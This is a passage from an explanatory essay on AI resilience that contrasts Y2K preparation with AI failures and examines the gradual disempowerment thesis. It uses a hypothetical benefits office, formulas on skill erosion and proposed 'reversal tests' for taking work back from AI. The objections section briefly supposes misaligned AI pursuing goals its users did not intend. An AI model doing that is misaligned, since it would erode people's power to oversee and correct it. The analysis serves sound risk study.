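The most important advantage in preparing for Y2K was that the fault was known. Programmers could search for two-digit years and tell when a repair had worked. An AI company can't search a model for every mistake it might make, and repairing one mistake may cause another. Organizations therefore have to prepare for kinds of failure, such as losing an AI provider for a week, without knowing what will cause them.

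Protecting against AI failures also has no end date, unlike the Y2K work. The Senate committee closed on 29 February 2000, and the international center was due to close the next day. An organization that coordinates protection against AI failures would have to be permanent, and would need to keep its funding through years in which little went wrong.

Other parts of the Y2K effort would transfer to AI more easily. Countries and sectors have a similar reason to cooperate, because AI failures threaten many of them at once. Many organizations made their first full list of systems and suppliers for Y2K, and they could now add the models, cloud regions and backups that each system uses. Auditors could ask for the list and proof of a recent test. Legal protection could cover honest warnings about a faulty model, as the 1998 act covered statements about Y2K. The first companies to test their backups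 could publish what they learned so others wouldn't have to repeat the work.

Governments could also create a deadline, for example by requiring every hospital to run for a day without its main AI provider before a certain date. Unlike 1 January 2000, however, a legal deadline can move, as it did when the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems.

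## Does outage resilience address gradual disempowerment?

Y2K repairs, backups and circuit breakers all protect against failures, but gradual disempowerment can happen while AI works well. It is the slow loss of people's influence over institutions as AI takes over the work that made people necessary.

### The thesis

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. A government funded by taxes on wages, for example, has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated. Workers can also strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

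AI can remove the need for people without breaking down or seeking power. The argument has four steps:

1. Organizations replace people with AI wherever it does the work better or more cheaply, and those that refuse fall behind their competitors.
2. These organizations then have less reason to serve people, who also have less to bargain with.
3. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that no longer need workers can still spend their profits on influencing politics, for example.
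4. Eventually, people can no longer win their influence back.

At a benefits office, gradual disempowerment could start when AI takes over caseworkers' decisions, even if payments still arrive on time. A caseworker who thinks a refusal is unfair can argue with a manager or help the applicant appeal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls such people institutional advocates and warns that the public loses them when organizations hand decisions to AI.

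### Objections to the thesis

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages may disappear but points out that people would still own the companies and machines, and that governments could tax whatever AI earned. On this view, the more likely danger is that a few owners and officials end up with most of the power. For everyone to lose influence, the AI would probably have to be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its users didn't intend. This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but a benefits claimant who owns no shares could still lose influence.

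The same essay argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish or incompetent. In a comment on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett compares the process to the aristocracy's loss of influence in the industrial revolution, which few people regret. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, and kept the same legal and economic opportunities as many of those people.

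*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on AI. But a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so this objection weakens as AI replaces more people.

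*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that people can respond to a slow problem as it emerges. This objection matters most for resilience because it holds only if people notice the loss and can still reverse it.

### Why no alarm sounds

Circuit breakers, canary releases and outage reports respond to faults, so they do nothing when an AI system works so well that an office stops employing people.

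Suppose the benefits office once had 200 caseworkers, who each decided five cases an hour. Over ten years, it hands all 1,000 hourly cases to AI. Waiting times fall from weeks to minutes, errors halve and the service almost never stops. Every figure that managers watch improves, and nothing alerts them when the last caseworker leaves.

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) uses the term "capability debt" for what happens when an organization keeps up its output by running down the skill, review and training it needs in the long run. This debt does not show up in productivity figures. In the mathematical model in *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), organizations with the same productivity can differ greatly in how well they adapt to something new.

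The office also has no financial reason to go back to using people. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) shows that once AI is cheaper than a person, after allowing for its risks, a cost-minimizing organization won't return the work to people unless something changes, such as a new rule or a greater risk of failure.

One respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, wrote that cheap, practical controls seldom address gradual disempowerment. But the same respondent estimated that these controls would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5%.

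### Do backups invite more dependence?

A stronger claim is that outage resilience makes disempowerment worse. If AI never seems to fail, managers have less reason to keep people who can work without it. Research on levees, the banks that hold back rivers, offers a way to test whether protection encourages people to take more risks.

Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, found that new levees raised the rate of home building by more than 50% compared with unprotected areas, and that the effect weakened but lasted for decades. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* describes a similar pattern across thousands of US levees and about 70 years of land-use records. Protection can also make people complacent and less prepared, according to studies discussed in *An interdisciplinary research agenda to explore the unintended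 consequences*.

More building doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit. Suppose a levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 10% to 1%, and the number of homes behind it doubles from 1,000 to 2,000. The average number of homes flooded each year falls from 100 to 20, but each flood hits twice as many. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* reports a similarly mixed result in one district on the Mississippi, where levees prevented $51 million of damage a year but raised the risk of damage for a third of the homes behind them.

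The levee comparison supports the claim that protection encourages dependence, but it can't show how much influence people would lose. Extra homes behind a levee do harm only if there is a flood, whereas dismissing the caseworkers removes the claimants' advocates even if the AI never fails.

No comparable study of AI backups seems to exist. The benefits office might dismiss its caseworkers to save their wages whether or not it had a second provider. The backup is more plausibly a cause of the dismissals if managers buy it in order to cut staff. Similarly, a scientist told CapRadio that the builders of a levee in Sacramento's Natomas district wanted to encourage construction (*Scientists say levees can increase flood risk and long term damage*, 2016). He thought levees made sense for protecting existing dense development. By the same reasoning, an office can buy a backup for the AI it already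 depends on without using it as a reason to dismiss the remaining staff.

### How manual capacity could help

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence with no realistic way to restore it. Keeping people who can do the work without AI helps keep recovery possible. An office with trained staff can reject a harmful update or take a task back from AI, and it can use drills to find out which tasks it can no longer do by hand. Using several providers also stops any one company from dictating terms.

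Which workers keep their skills may matter as much as how much skill remains overall. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models workers who choose between AI and their own expertise. Two groups with the same AI use and the same average skill can end up with one relying fully on AI and the other returning fully to independent work. The return depends on skill among people who don't use AI. This suggests keeping a team that regularly works without AI, instead of relying on experts who use it every day.

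It is also much easier to rebuild a skill before it disappears. In *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), the speed of learning without AI is proportional to

(H + 0.01) × (1 − H)

where *H* is skill on a scale from 0 to 1. The first factor reflects the idea that people need some skill to learn more. Staff with half their skill left relearn about 25 times as fast as staff with none (0.255 compared with 0.01).

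Models disagree about how much practice people need. Park and colleagues' simulation preserved 92% more skill when people did 20% of tasks without AI. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives the minimum share of cases that people must work on as

γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

where γ is the rate of forgetting, φ the rate of learning and π the share of cases the AI gets wrong. If γ and φ are equal, staff must work on 91% of cases when the AI fails on 10% of them, and 99% when it fails on 1%. More reliable AI therefore requires more practice. But this result assumes that people learn only from cases the AI gets wrong. If they learned equally from every case they worked on, the share would be 50% however reliable the AI was.

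None of these figures is reliable enough to base a quota on. Park and colleagues estimated the speed of forgetting in each field from a single measured decline. One of those declines, from the Polish colonoscopy study, has an uncertain cause.

### Two benefits offices

Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 claims an hour, 10% of them urgent. One has three interchangeable AI providers and no caseworkers. The other has one provider and 30 trained caseworkers, who together can decide 150 claims an hour.

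| Event | Three providers, no caseworkers | One provider, 30 caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| One provider fails for six hours | No backlog, if the other two can each take 50% more work | 5,100 claims wait, none of them urgent |
| All three providers fail for six hours | 6,000 claims wait, 600 of them urgent | 5,100 claims wait, none of them urgent |
| A provider doubles its price | The office moves its work to the others | The office pays or finds a new provider |
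| Every model misreads a new law in the same way | Nobody in the office decides claims independently | Caseworkers may notice if they decide some claims themselves |
| Parliament wants people to decide all refusals, 300 an hour | The office has to hire and train 60 people from nothing | The office can do half at once and needs 30 more people |

The first office copes far better with the most common kind of outage. It also has more power over its providers, but that power belongs to managers, who can choose only which AI to use. The second office can choose whether to use AI for some of its work.

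But skill alone doesn't give the caseworkers much power. If ministers ordered an unlawful cut in payments and all 30 caseworkers refused to carry it out, the AI could still process every claim. They could stop the cut only if the law required a person to approve it.

Even then, approval has to involve judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) warns that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone while producing work that departs from those people's values. A caseworker who signs off on each refusal in five seconds has little influence over the decisions.

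Keeping 30 caseworkers also keeps only those 30 people useful to the office. It doesn't restore the bargaining power of the thousands of claimants whose work the economy no longer needs. The second office preserves more human influence than the first, but the difference is a small part of what Kulveit et al. fear losing.

### What each method preserves

| Method | Service | Human skill | Human power to change course |
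|---|---|---|---|
| Several providers | Strong protection if their failures are independent | None | Power to leave a provider, but not to stop using AI |
| Open-weight backup | Protects against outages and cutoffs | Technical skill only | Independence from a provider |
| Speed limits and circuit breakers | Limit the damage from a fault | None | Time to act, if somebody knows what to do |
| Firebreaks and staged releases | Limit how many people a fault reaches | None | A chance to reject a new version |
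| Manual fallback with regular practice | Covers essential cases | Strong protection | A real alternative, if staff have authority |
| Stress tests and drills | Find weak backups | Some, if people do the work | Evidence of what the office can't take back |
| Reliability standards | Set a minimum level of service | Only if they require trained staff | Little, and they may discourage switching AI off |
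| Outage reports | Help prevent repeat failures | None | Evidence for regulators and the public |

Reliability standards can bring the two aims into conflict. *Human empowerment in an AI society* argues that standardization usually increases reliability by leaving less room for human judgment and intervention. If a rule requires the benefits office to decide every claim within an hour, the office could not return the work to people without breaking the rule. A standard that applied only to urgent claims would leave the office more room to do so.

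### Testing whether an office could turn back

An outage drill tests whether an office can manage without AI for a few hours. A reversal test would determine whether the office could take work back from AI permanently, how long that would take and what it would cost.

According to *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), such a test should check that evidence of a problem reaches somebody with the authority to order a correction, and that a workable alternative exists. A hospital with the authority to suspend its AI lacks a workable alternative if it can't treat patients safely without it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) calls a manual fallback "fictional" when the organization has let the old process decay, and recommends testing the fallback by using it.

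The benefits office could run the test on one type of decision, such as refusals of disability claims:

1. Caseworkers decide a sample for a month without seeing the AI's answers. *The Institutional Window* cites an experiment in which correct ratings by inexperienced readers of medical scans fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI's suggestions were wrong.
2. The sample includes unfamiliar cases, such as claims under a new law.
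3. Independent reviewers compare the caseworkers' decisions with the AI's.
4. The office publishes how long it would need to return all such decisions to people.
5. A body outside the office, such as a parliamentary committee, can order the return.

The time needed to return to human staff would provide the missing warning, because it can grow even while the service improves. Suppose the office wants to return to 200 caseworkers, each experienced caseworker can train one recruit at a time, and training takes six months. Starting with 30, the office would have 60 after six months, 120 after a year and 240 after 18 months. Starting with five, it would need three years. With none, it would have to find trainers elsewhere, which may be impossible if other offices have dismissed their experienced caseworkers too.

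The office can keep using the AI if it makes fairer decisions, since the test doesn't assume that people should take the work back. People also don't need to preserve every skill. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) proposes "governable dependence", in which people can observe their reliance on AI and keep the abilities their role requires. At the benefits office, judging whether a refusal is fair matters more than calculating a payment by hand.

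Reversal tests would cost money every year, and an institution that regards human judgment as a costly delay has reason to cut them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that this attitude leads to more delegation, which weakens people's ability to object. The tests would therefore need legal protection and a budget that the office doesn't control.

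Knowing that an office could return to human caseworkers doesn't give anyone a reason to order it, either. A government that no longer depends on its citizens' taxes may not act on a report that the office could rehire its caseworkers within 18 months. Claimants would still need votes, courts or some other source of power that doesn't depend on their work.
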